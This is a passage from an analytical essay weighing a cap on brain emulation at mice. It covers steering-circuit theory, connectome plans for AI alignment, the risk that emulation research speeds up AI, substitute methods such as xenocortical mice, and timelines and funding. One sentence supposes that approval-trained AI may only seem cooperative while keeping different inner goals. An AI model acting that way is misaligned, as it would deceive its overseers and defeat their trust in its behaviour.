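Byrnes adds another mechanism for people. He suggests that when someone thinks about another person, the brain briefly stops attending to sensations from its own body. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person, so the steering subsystem can respond to it, for example by making a friend's pleasure rewarding. He thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked, because a friend who catches your eye and smiles is probably thinking about you.

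In the online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors, but he calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Marblestone lists evidence that fits the broad picture. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions held many separate innate rules while the cortex repeated one general design. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the tutor's song than expected, but these signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. Rewards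 in the brain can therefore depend on what the animal has learned and on which other animals are present. None of these findings shows that the predictors work as Byrnes describes, and Marblestone says that testing the details would require large new brain-mapping projects.

How useful this would be for AI depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects that language models will fall short of general intelligence and that developers will turn to systems that learn continuously from rewards, as brains do. Marblestone concedes that the theory would be of little use to AI safety if language models reach general intelligence first.

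### A map or an emulation?

Marblestone and Andrew Payne want to start by mapping brains. In IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment*, they ask the US government for $150 million over five years to produce five connectomes. Two would come from mice, one male and one female, and the others from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies, and a tree shrew, which is strongly territorial. Comparing them could show which circuits vary with a species' social life. Both have a stake in the plan, since Payne runs E11 Bio, a Convergent Research organisation that develops the mapping technology.

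They argue that training AI on people's approval shapes how it behaves but may leave its inner goals unchanged, like a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative. This explains why someone would want a better source of rewards, but it isn't evidence that rewards modelled on a mammal's would produce better goals.

The cap would allow the whole plan, since it doesn't restrict mapping. A mouse emulation would also let researchers experiment. They could remove the loneliness circuit from an emulated newborn, let it grow up, and compare what its cortex learned with what an unaltered copy's cortex learned. This would require far more than the minimum standard for an emulation. The emulated mouse would have to learn as a real mouse does, with working chemical signals and other convincing mice to grow up with.

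Steering circuits may also be unusually hard to emulate from a wiring map. Byrnes gives an example in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. While a mother suckles her young, certain neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes her milk flow. The neurons have no synapses or electrical junctions that could synchronise them, and researchers took about twenty years to explain the pulses. In their 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which usually receive signals, and the chemicals drift to neighbouring cells, a route that a map of synapses would not show.

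Byrnes argues that describing what the neurons do is much easier than reproducing it from the properties of single cells. For AI safety, a description might be enough. A developer who wanted to copy an innate drive into an AI would need to know what triggers the drive and what the animal learns from it, but not how the cells carry it out. An emulation would then be useful mainly for checking the description.

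Even descriptions are slow to produce. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. He wants connectomes so that researchers can choose the most important groups to study first.

### From mouse drives to human values

Mice and people share some social instincts, such as caring for their young and disliking isolation. In both species, the hypothalamus and brainstem play a large part in innate behaviour. Findings about the hypothalamus in rodents can carry over to people, as the sleeping pills that came from rodent research show.

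But an instinct that two species share can still work differently in each. The male mice that kill pups are also following their steering subsystem, and nobody would want that rule in an AI system. Developers might be able to copy the way a few fixed rules shape a flexible learner, but they would have to take the rules themselves from human instincts or from their own ideas about what an AI should care about.

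The human rules will be hard to find. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Understanding control instinctive behaviour* explains that the human hypothalamus is too small for functional MRI to show clearly, so researchers can't easily check their mouse findings in living people. Under the cap, they could still map the human hypothalamus and brainstem from donated brains, and the narrow version would let them build a detailed model of both regions.

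Some human drives may have no useful counterpart in mice. Byrnes thinks the wish to be liked and admired causes much of people's norm-following and status-seeking. He thinks this wish depends on representing how someone else feels about you, and it isn't clear to what extent mice can do that. Pfaff and Adolphs, in *Social Neuroscience*, speculate that human social behaviour may differ in kind from that of every other species. If they are right, a mouse emulation would show how brains come to have social drives but leave out the ones that matter most for human morality.

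Other parts of morality are not in the steering subsystem of any species. Promises depend on language, and fair trials depend on institutions that took centuries to develop. People with much the same instincts have defended slavery and campaigned to abolish it. A complete account of human instincts might explain why both groups cared what their neighbours thought of them, but it couldn't establish which group was right or explain why opinion changed.

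Language models already learn much of that side of morality from human writing, so the mouse research addresses a different problem, how to make a system that knows what people value also care about them. Byrnes argues that if human brains can produce kind people, a sufficiently similar AI could be kind too. But people with the same kind of steering subsystem can also be cruel, so copying it would not guarantee a kind AI.

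### Other lessons from animal brains

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, covers several other ways of using neuroscience, three of which are relevant to what a mouse emulation could offer.

The first use is making AI perception more robust. Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an AI system misidentify what it shows. Animals' visual systems seem harder to fool in this way, so AI vision might improve if developers copied how brains represent a scene. Mice could supply some of the principles, but macaques would be better for anything that depends on sharp central vision. Wang and colleagues' network is a start because it imitates mouse visual cortex, but that doesn't show that an AI system built on it would make fewer mistakes. Even under the cap, researchers could fit a similar network to recordings from living macaques,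 so this use would lose little.

The second is a model of a whole animal with a virtual body, which could show how a brain pursues its goals while keeping its body out of danger. The plan starts with worms and flies, then moves to mice, and no part of it requires a primate. For mice, a commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* suggests filling a laboratory with cameras and sensors, then training a neural network to move a digital mouse exactly as the real ones move. Unlike an emulation, the resulting simulation might imitate a mouse's caution without containing the drives that cause it.

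The third is to test interpretability methods, which are techniques for working out what is happening inside a neural network. Researchers often can't tell whether a method's explanation of a language model is correct. In an emulated mouse, they could check some of the answers. They already know what happens when the galanin neurons switch on, so a good method should identify those neurons as important for parenting without being given that information.

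Work on small nervous systems suggests this would be a demanding test. Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience on a group of about thirty neurons that controls movements in a lobster's stomach. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. Either this circuit or the fly would be a cheaper first test than a mouse. A mouse emulation would be valuable later, to check whether methods that work on small circuits also work on 70 million neurons.

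### The case that the research does harm

The 2026 online post argues that emulation research is net harmful because of the order in which results would arrive. According to the post, researchers will learn to reproduce the brain's machinery part by part, and some parts will be usable long before the whole is. The post counts an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation, along with any tool or method for building one.

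AI companies would be better placed than neuroscientists to exploit these partial results. The companies could take any learning method the neuroscientists had found and use ordinary machine learning to fill in what was missing. The product might be more capable than today's AI and much less human than an emulation. On this view, solving anything from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and the benefit comes only when the work is finished. The post argues that a project would be unlikely to keep its discoveries secret for the many years this would take. It mentions Flourish, a company that has $500 million and wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

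In the comments, a supporter of emulation replies that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The post's author answers that the danger comes from what other people might do with it, such as copying the mouse's cortex, making it many times larger and training it. Doing this neuron by neuron would be expensive, so a developer would gain much more by working out how the cortex learns and running the same method cheaply.

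The same commenter points out that AI companies are already making rapid progress without neuroscience. The author's reply raises a problem for plans to use emulations for safety. These plans assume that a human brain can do something important that AI can't yet do. If so, the project will have put that ability into a computer before it finishes, and developers could use it in AI. Halting AI development wouldn't solve this problem, because emulation research could still uncover better learning methods during the halt and make the halt harder to maintain.

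Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate whole human brains would probably do harm, but he defends mapping the steering subsystem. Developers can build a powerful AI without knowing how brains generate compassion, so they won't necessarily discover it on the way, and publishing it would do little to speed them up. He also thinks a whole-brain map would reveal little new about the cortex, which neuroscientists have studied in tens of thousands of papers. A connectome captures the brain at one moment, but AI developers would want to know how it learns.

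The author is unconvinced, arguing that research that avoids the workings of intelligence may be safe to publish but, for the same reason, probably won't solve alignment. The author and Byrnes also disagree about how long advanced AI will take. The author thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, which makes delay more attractive, while Byrnes puts the chance of that below half.

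### How much faster would AI arrive?

In an appendix to a memo, Djbinder tries to measure the harm by estimating how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
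| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the acceleration as a fraction of a year. In the central case that is 3 per cent of 7 per cent of 365 days, or about 0.8 days. The answer doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. If AI takes longer, neuroscience has more progress to contribute to, but the $100 million is a smaller share of the neuroscience done in the meantime, and the two effects cancel.

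The memo bases its low figure for neuroscience partly on history. It judges that neuroscience strongly influenced only two of 20 important advances in deep learning, the idea of neural networks and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. It finds no meaningful influence on transformers, the design behind today's language models. The high figure allows for a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience produces a breakthrough equivalent to five years of AI progress.

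These numbers are for an average $100 million of neuroscience, whereas the post's argument is about research that succeeds. The post accepts that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to the field not having got far enough to be useful. An accurate mouse emulation would be a much bigger achievement than anything in the memo's history. If it had even a 1 per cent chance of bringing advanced AI forward by a year, the expected speed-up from that alone would be nearly four days. The emulation could also cost up to $1 billion, which would raise the central estimate to about eight days.

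Eight days is a small acceleration, and whether it matters depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The estimate is a good reason not to treat every neuroscience grant as a threat. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a successful emulation, because nobody knows whether the brain's learning methods would improve on what AI developers already have.

### What the cap would leave in place

If the post is right, stopping at the mouse would leave most of the harm in place. A mouse has a cortex, a striatum and a dopamine system, and the learning methods that AI developers might want to copy are probably similar in all mammals. By the time anyone had emulated a mouse well enough for it to learn, those methods would already be in software and perhaps published. The cap would then forbid human emulation, which was supposed to justify the risk.

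The cap would help more if the valuable methods were specific to primates, for example because they relied on the granular prefrontal cortex or on unusual computations in human dendrites. But the narrow cap allows detailed models of those areas and cells, which the post would count as partial emulations. Only the broad cap would stop that work, and neither version would stop anyone from publishing maps and recordings. The cap might do more to reduce the harm by deterring funders whose real interest is human emulation.

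A rule designed to prevent this harm would restrict research by brain region rather than by species. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a 2023 post about existential risk from AI, Byrnes says he would like researchers to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex second, ideally after a very long gap. That order would favour studying the human hypothalamus over emulating a mouse's cortex, even though the cap allows the mouse emulation.

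## Could other methods supply what the cap forbids?

An accurate human emulation would let researchers observe and change every cell in a working human brain. No existing method can do that, but several can do part of it, and some use real human brains, so copying errors are not a concern. Anything these methods can supply would not be lost under the cap.

### Living tissue from surgery

Surgeons often have to remove healthy cortex to reach a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures, and researchers carry it to the laboratory in cold, oxygenated fluid. Fresh slices usually last a day or two, and cultured ones can last for weeks.

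Researchers can use the slices to study wiring as well as single cells. In 2024 Yangfan Peng, Jörg Geiger and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin reported recordings from almost 1,170 neurons, up to ten at once, in tissue from 23 patients. They tested about 7,200 possible connections. Signals mostly flowed one way through the human networks, whereas pairs of rodent neurons more often signal in both directions. A modeller could use that result to correct a wiring rule taken from mice.

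Surgical tissue could also replace some of the drug testing people want from a human emulation. If a drug acts on sodium channels, researchers can test it on human neurons and abandon it if it works only in mouse cells. But a slice has no moods or behaviour, and slicing cuts most of the long fibres that connect it to other areas. Researchers also get only the tissue that surgeons remove, which is far more often temporal cortex than area 25, where experiments on fear gave opposite results in rats and marmosets.

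### Recordings from patients

Some people with severe epilepsy spend a week or more in hospital with electrodes in their brains so doctors can find where their seizures start. Others stay awake for part of a brain operation. If they agree, researchers can record from single neurons while the patients listen, talk or solve problems.

In 2023 Matthew Leonard, Edward Chang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported recordings from 685 neurons in a part of the cortex that processes speech, made while patients listened to sentences. They used Neuropixels, thin probes with hundreds of recording sites. Neurons only millimetres apart responded to different features, such as particular speech sounds or the pitch of the voice. A year later Mohsen Jamali, Ziv Williams and colleagues in Boston described neurons in the prefrontal cortex that responded to the meanings of words,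 including some that distinguished "son" from "sun".

Recordings of neurons in human patients already supply some of the science of language that a mouse emulation could not. They also help researchers study consciousness, because patients can say what they saw. But a recording of 685 neurons covers only about one in 125 million of the neurons in a human brain. Researchers also can't return a patient's brain to its state before a question and ask the question again.

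*Large-scale neurophysiology and single-cell profiling in human neuroscience* proposes using recordings to map what a patch of cortex does while the patient is awake, then keeping that patch alive in culture after a surgeon removes it. Researchers could learn which genes are active in the area that helped the patient understand a sentence. An emulation would also link cells' properties to their roles, but across the whole brain.

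Doctors can sometimes study even area 25 directly. In 2023 Helen Mayberg, Christopher Rozell and colleagues reported on ten people with severe depression who had electrodes implanted beside area 25. After 24 weeks of stimulation, nine had improved substantially. In six of them, the electrodes picked up a pattern of activity that tracked recovery. The study had no placebo group, and the electrodes measured the combined activity of many cells. Still, psychiatrists learned something about area 25 in people that they would otherwise have to infer from another species.

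### Detailed models of one human region

A regional model combines measurements from surgical tissue into a working circuit, much as the Blue Brain Project did for rats. In 2022, Heng Kang Yao, Etay Hay and colleagues in Toronto published a model of a patch of human cortex with 1,000 detailed neurons. To study depression, they weakened the output of one class of inhibitory interneuron by 40 per cent, because post-mortem brain tissue from depressed people suggests that these cells are less effective than usual. The model's neurons then fired more at rest, which made a stimulus harder to detect. Hay's group later simulated a drug that strengthens this inhibition, and the circuit recovered.

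This is a small version of the psychiatric experiment that a human emulation could make possible, with human cells and a human drug target. But it depends on a guess about what goes wrong in depression. The drug worked partly because the researchers had built the fault it corrects into the model. A circuit that detects stimuli poorly might explain why depressed people have trouble concentrating, but it doesn't explain why they feel hopeless.

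Larger regional models would replace more of what the cap forbids. For example, a model of areas 25, 32 and 46 might explain the reversed results in rats and marmosets. But it would need inputs from the rest of the brain, which researchers would have to invent or take from recordings.

### Coarse models of one patient's brain

Epilepsy surgeons need to know which tissue to remove from each patient. The Virtual Epileptic Patient, developed by Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille, divides the brain into 162 regions and represents each with a few equations that can produce a seizure. An MRI scan shows how strongly the patient's regions are connected. Software then adjusts how easily each region starts a seizure until the model matches recordings of the patient's seizures. Doctors can delete a region from the model and see whether the simulated seizures stop.

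In 2023 Huifang Wang, Jirsa and colleagues tested the method on the records of 53 patients. For the 25 who had undergone surgery, they compared the regions the model identified as sources of seizures with the regions surgeons had removed. About 3 per cent of the identified regions remained in patients whose seizures had stopped, compared with about 41 per cent in those whose seizures continued. The model may have found harmful tissue that the surgeons missed. But the researchers already knew how the operations had turned out, and a trial planned for 356 patients was still under way when they published.

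Planning one patient's treatment seemed to need an emulation of that patient's brain, but for epilepsy surgery a coarse model may be nearly as good. Each cortical region in the model stands for roughly a hundred million neurons. A seizure involves millions of neurons firing together, so averages capture much of what matters. They would capture much less of a disorder that depended on a few types of cell, and nothing of a particular memory.

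### AI models that predict brain activity

An AI model can learn to predict what a brain scanner will record when a person watches a film. TRIBE, which Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta built in 2025, runs the film's pictures, sound and dialogue through existing AI models, then uses the results to predict activity in 1,000 patches of cortex. It was trained on scans of four people who had each spent dozens of hours in the scanner, and it won an international competition for such models. On films unlike those in its training data, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the recordings, though scans are so noisy that even a perfect model would score well below 1.

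A psychologist who wants to know how people follow a story could try thousands of clips on such a model, then show the most promising ones to volunteers. That would save some of the repetition that people want emulations for. But each patch contains around 16 million neurons, and the scanner takes more than a second to record each image. Nobody could silence a cell in TRIBE or give it a drug, and the same is true of Wang and colleagues' network for the mouse visual cortex.

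It would be no better as a basis for safe AI, because Thiergart's objection to training a network on brain activity would apply to it too.

### Language models as a source on human values

Djbinder doubted that studying an emulated person's values would add much to the knowledge already in language models, and experiments partly support this. In 2023 Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to rate 464 moral scenarios. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. But agreement with an average can hide deep disagreement between groups, and some of the scenarios may have been in the model's training data.

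Language models can also imitate the opinions of particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. The model reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as they reproduced their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

Given results like these, a developer who wants to know what people would approve of has little reason to wait for an emulation. But a language model is no replacement for a trustworthy researcher, because a model that answers a survey as someone would might not act as that person would when given power.

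### Mice with a cortex of human cells

The most unusual substitute is a living mouse whose cortex consists mostly of human cells. In September 2026, a Stanford University team led by Sergiu Pașca reported in *Nature* that it had bred such "xenocortical" mice. *Xenocortical mice* (2026), by law professor Nita Farahany and neuroscientist Anil Seth, examines the results in detail. One of the two served on the project's unpaid advisory board.

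In *Scientists replace mouse cortex with human brain tissue to study neurological disorders* (Dolan, 2026), Pașca says that living human brain tissue is mostly out of reach and that animals cannot fully reproduce human genetics. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2022) describes his group's earlier transplants of human tissue into newborn rats. *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened* (Starr, 2026) reports that the slow-growing human neurons had to compete for space with the rats' own.

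To remove the competition, Konstantin Kaganovsky and colleagues at Stanford engineered mice with weak immune systems and about 98 per cent of the cortex and hippocampus missing. A few days after the mice were born, the team implanted 30- to 60-day-old cortical organoids, which are small balls of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. Three months later, human tissue made up 91.9 per cent of the cortex by volume in the seven animals the team measured. The deeper parts of the brain were still mouse tissue, as were the eyes, ears and whiskers, and Pașca told Starr that "the most important point is that these are still mice".

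Fibres from the transplanted tissue reached the animal's thalamus and spinal cord, and waves of activity crossed the tissue in about a tenth of a second. According to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*, the tissue contained about three times as many of one type of long-distance neuron as earlier transplants. Some cells resembled von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells found in humans and a few other large-brained species but not in rodents.

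The tissue also seemed to help the mice. In a Y-shaped maze, ordinary mice and xenocortical mice did better than chance at remembering where they had been, while mice with no cortex and no transplant did not. This doesn't show how the human cells helped, though, and other abilities did not return. Both the xenocortical mice and the mice with no cortex and no transplant were poor at linking a signal to an event that followed after a gap.

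International Business Times describes the animals' behaviour as generally comparable to that of normal mice, but Farahany and Seth point out several differences. The xenocortical mice spent less time in the middle of a test chamber than the other two groups did, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of anxiety. If the transplant did make them anxious, that would complicate using them to test anxiety drugs.

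For disorders that begin before birth, the mice may be more useful than an emulation of an adult brain. When the team exposed them to five hours of low oxygen, the human tissue was badly damaged and the animals walked unsteadily, somewhat like children with cerebral palsy. Normal mice and mice without a transplant were largely unaffected. Pașca also hopes to study schizophrenia, epilepsy and profound autism (Stanford Report, *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders*, 2026). Researchers can also grow organoids from a patient's skin cells, so the transplanted tissue would carry that patient's genes, though none of their memories.

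The main limit is the tissue's age. After about six months, it still resembled the cortex of a fetus halfway through pregnancy. It had no proper layers and lacked the inhibitory interneurons that normally migrate into the cortex from elsewhere in the brain. Adding a second type of organoid might supply those cells, but the slow pace of human development is harder to overcome. The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas* explains that human cortical neurons take years to mature, while mouse neurons take a few weeks. A laboratory mouse seldom lives longer than three years, so it would probably die before the tissue resembled adult human cortex. Its skull also has room for only a tiny part of a human cortex.

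### Would the substitutes be allowed, and would they suffer?

The narrow cap would allow all these methods, but the broad cap would rule out detailed regional models. A substitute that might itself suffer could also defeat the purpose of a rule against suffering.

| Substitute | Forbidden by the broad cap? | Could it suffer? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical tissue | No | Very unlikely in a thin slice |
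| Recordings from patients | No | The patient can, but can also refuse |
| Detailed regional model | Yes | More plausible as the region grows |
| Coarse patient model | Probably not | Unlikely, since it has no individual cells |
| Brain-activity predictor | No | No more likely than for similar AI |
| Language model | No | Disputed |
| Human-cell mouse | No | Yes, if ordinary mice can |

The broad cap would therefore do the most damage to research on human circuits. Researchers could still collect human cells and recordings, but they could not build a detailed model from them to test whether the data explained anything or to measure the species gap in a patch of human cortex.

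A cap on human emulation could move the ethical problem to animals with human brain tissue, such as the human-cell mouse, because laboratories might put more effort into them. Farahany and Seth think that the mouse's transplanted cortex may contribute no experience yet, because its activity looks more like a fetus's than a waking animal's. But some theories hold that the brainstem is enough for basic experience, and the mouse's own brainstem is intact. Farahany and Seth found no sign of human-like abilities in the results, but they warn that this could change as the tissue matures, and that researchers can get the evidence only by creating the animals. Researchers would also have to create a human emulation to test it for suffering.

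Existing laws would not stop this shift. Louisiana makes it a crime to create an animal with a brain "derived wholly or predominately from human neural tissues", and Arizona has a nearly identical law. Both exempt tissue transplanted after birth, which is when the Stanford team transplanted theirs. Farahany and Seth want an independent review before anyone lets the tissue mature further, adds more types of organoid or uses a new host species. They would also require anyone who wants to use pigs or monkeys to show what those animals would provide that a mouse could not.

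### The losses that remain

Researchers could combine some of these methods. They can already embed a detailed model of a patch of neurons in a coarse model of the whole brain, so that each affects the other. A psychiatrist could model human area 25 cell by cell, use averages for the rest of the brain, and check the result against patients with implanted electrodes. That might be enough to choose a target for stimulation. It would fail if the illness depended on which cells in area 25 contacted which cells elsewhere, because the coarse part of the model doesn't represent individual cells.

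Drug testing would therefore lose less than it first appears. Human tissue can show whether a drug acts on human cells, a regional model can suggest what it does to a circuit, and a clinical trial can show whether patients improve. But none of these methods shows how one step leads to the next. If a drug calmed the circuit but didn't help the patient, an accurate human emulation could show where the effect was lost.

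The science of thought would lose more. Researchers can record from hundreds of neurons while a patient talks, and AI models can predict the broad pattern of activity across the cortex. But researchers would need an emulation of a complete human brain to follow a sentence, neuron by neuron, from the ear to a spoken reply, or to rerun the same moment with one cell changed and see whether the reply was different.

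The substitutes help least when people want an emulated human rather than the knowledge gained from one. Language models can describe human values well enough to replace much of the plan to study those values in an emulation, but they can't replace a copied alignment researcher whose character has the same internal causes as the original's, or an enhanced person who started out with human motives. Surgical tissue and brain scanning can't replace uploading for someone who hopes to survive that way.

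## When would the cap start to cost anything?

Science and AI safety would lose nothing directly from the narrow cap until someone can emulate a primate brain. Forecasts for a human emulation run from the late 2040s to well into the next century, so the cap could cause large direct losses within 25 years or none for a hundred. It could do indirect damage much sooner, by discouraging people from paying for a mouse emulation.

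### Dates and budgets

Schons gives the most specific forecast. If researchers first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion. A human emulation would follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. Delays could add ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human.

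Neuroscientists in general expect to wait much longer. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, and did the same for a mouse and a human. The table gives their median answers alongside Schons's dates.

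| Forecast | Worm | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic | No date | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, with delays | No date | 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Survey, 10% confident | 2035 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Survey, 50% confident | 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Survey, 90% confident | 2055 | 2095 | 2200 |

The typical respondent thought that even the worm, with its 300 neurons, would probably take longer than Schons allows for a mouse. They disagree partly because they define success differently. The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original brain's, so an emulation of a person would have to include their memories. Schons means a generic emulation, which should be easier.

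The survey's dates are also less precise than they look. Respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean 2115 or 2135. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues received replies from only 7 per cent of the computational neuroscientists and 12 per cent of the memory specialists they contacted. About a tenth of respondents put the chance that anyone would ever emulate a human below 10 per cent. If they are right, the cap will probably never cause any direct loss.

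Schons bases his forecast on conversations with experts and on technological trends, which have moved quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and correcting the traced neurons by hand costing $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million, although elsewhere in his essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years.

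He puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, more than the tens of billions he expects the whole emulation to cost. The higher figure is based on today's prices for microscopes and data storage, so his forecast for the 2040s requires those prices to fall a long way.

### From a mouse brain to a human one

To trace every synapse, a microscope has to record the brain in cubes, or voxels, about 10 nanometres across. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 million billion voxels. A fast electron microscope records about 200 million voxels a second, so it would need about 80 years to record the whole brain. Twenty microscopes could finish in four years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume and would take one microscope roughly 190,000 years.

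Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue, might be faster. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one version that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours, in enough detail to trace neurons densely. Another version records voxels 56 times as fast, but too coarsely to trace every connection. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that engineers can combine the detail of the first with the speed of the second. The monkeys' brain volumes are calculated from the same survey's estimates of how much data their brains would produce.

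| Brain | Volume (cubic centimetres) | Electron microscope (years) | Expansion, speed so far (years) | Expansion, hoped-for speed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.5 | 80 | 370 | 7 |
| Marmoset | 6 | 900 | 4,300 | 80 |
| Macaque | 100 | 16,000 | 75,000 | 1,400 |
| Human | 1,200 | 190,000 | 890,000 | 16,000 |

Real projects would take longer than this, because microscopes stop for repairs and samples go wrong. The Wellcome Trust expected 20 electron microscopes to take about five years to scan a mouse brain, or 100 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues think a five-year scan would take 40 to 50 microscopes, at least twice as many.

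Neither Schons nor the survey gives a date for emulating monkeys, the first animals the cap would rule out. A marmoset brain needs only about 11 times as much scanning as a mouse brain, and 200 electron microscopes could scan it in under five years. The cap could therefore cause direct losses well before a human emulation was possible.

Turning the images into a wiring diagram is a separate problem. According to Schons, checking the tracing of a single rodent neuron costs about $1,000. At that price, checking the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 trillion. To map a human brain for about $1 billion, the entire process would have to cost one cent per neuron.

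### How far could AI shorten the wait?

PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool that Google Research released in 2025, already cuts the human work of checking by a factor of about 80. Many experts expect software to take over nearly all of that work soon.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the rest of the work as much. Somebody still has to preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue, and many of those steps are limited by how fast the chemistry happens. The work also has dozens of interdependent stages, so a delay in one delays the others. Researchers might also find that they need to label hundreds of kinds of molecule, rather than just a few, to predict how a neuron behaves.

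These are good reasons to expect a minimum time, but it might be short. Given enough money, the scan itself need not take decades. At the hoped-for speed in the table, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the existing fast microscopes at $175,000 to $250,000 each. At that price, 16,000 would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion. A very capable AI could help design the instruments, run the factories and trace the neurons.

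The biology would be harder to speed up. To learn how synapses change over eight weeks, researchers have to watch some for eight weeks. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to stain an important molecule would have to start again with another brain. Even with AI's help, a careful team would practice on mice first, which the cap allows.

Advanced AI could therefore shrink the gap between the first mouse emulation and the first human one from a decade or more to a year or two. Survey respondents gave their dates in 2024, before PATHFINDER and two more years of progress in AI. It would be risky for a government to assume it had until 2125.

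### A ban from 2035 to 2055

Suppose governments forbid primate emulation from 2035 to 2055. If researchers could otherwise have emulated a human in 2048, the ban would delay human emulation by seven years. It would cause no delay if human emulation were not possible until 2125, 70 years after the ban ends. If a marmoset emulation would have been possible in 2042, the ban would also prevent 13 years of experiments on it.

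The median survey respondent gave human emulation a 10 per cent chance by 2075, so presumably a smaller one by 2055. If Schons's optimistic date had a 20 per cent chance of being right, and human emulation would otherwise come after 2055, the average delay would be 1.4 years.

The harm from delaying human emulation from 2048 to 2055 would depend on what people wanted it for. Psychiatry would lose seven years of better drug tests and could then start to catch up. An AI safety plan that depended on human emulations during a halt in AI development might fail completely if the halt collapsed in 2052. Researchers who wanted to know how the brain produces speech would get the same answer seven years later.

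### Would funders still pay for the mouse?

The cap could do indirect harm from the day a government announced it, if funders who wanted a human emulation stopped paying for the mouse. A mouse programme would be hard to fund without them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that basic neuroscience has received about $0.5 billion a year worldwide over the past 20 years. A $1 billion mouse emulation would use up two years of that funding, so it would need new money.

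Suppose the programme could raise $100 million a year and would take ten years. If 30 per cent of the money came from people who cared only about emulating a human brain, and the cap led them all to withdraw, the programme would take just over 14 years. The cap would add about four years to the research it was meant to permit.

Nobody knows the real share, but several large funders seem to have other reasons to pay. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a five-year, $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping connections across the brain. Much of this work is on mice, and the cap would allow all of it. The Allen Institute justifies even human emulation mainly by how it could help with diseases such as Alzheimer's and with drug discovery, and an accurate mouse emulation would serve part of that purpose. Marblestone and Payne, who want connectomes of mice and other small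 mammals for AI safety, don't need a human emulation, and neither does Flourish, which is looking for the brain's core algorithm.

Other supporters would probably leave. The Carboncopies Foundation wants to preserve people's minds, which mouse research cannot do. Zanichelli and colleagues hope success in small animals will help justify spending on mammals, which suggests they expect each stage to attract money partly because it could lead to the next. But they want the research to happen, so their view is weak evidence of what funders would do.

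Zanichelli and colleagues also expect mouse and human emulation to have different funders. For a mouse-scale programme they suggest a large group of philanthropists or a successor to the American government's BRAIN Initiative. For human emulation they imagine governments, philanthropists and industry working together on the scale of the Human Genome Project. If they are right, many of the eventual funders of human emulation are not yet funding any emulation work, so a cap can't make them withdraw money from the mouse programme.

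Mouse research can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to a cap. A $33 million Harvard-led project to map part of the mouse hippocampus appears to have been hurt by a change in priorities at the National Institutes of Health in early 2025, though the technical work has continued. A cap might even attract some donors who would support emulation only if they were sure it would stop short of people.

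### What happens when a ban ends?

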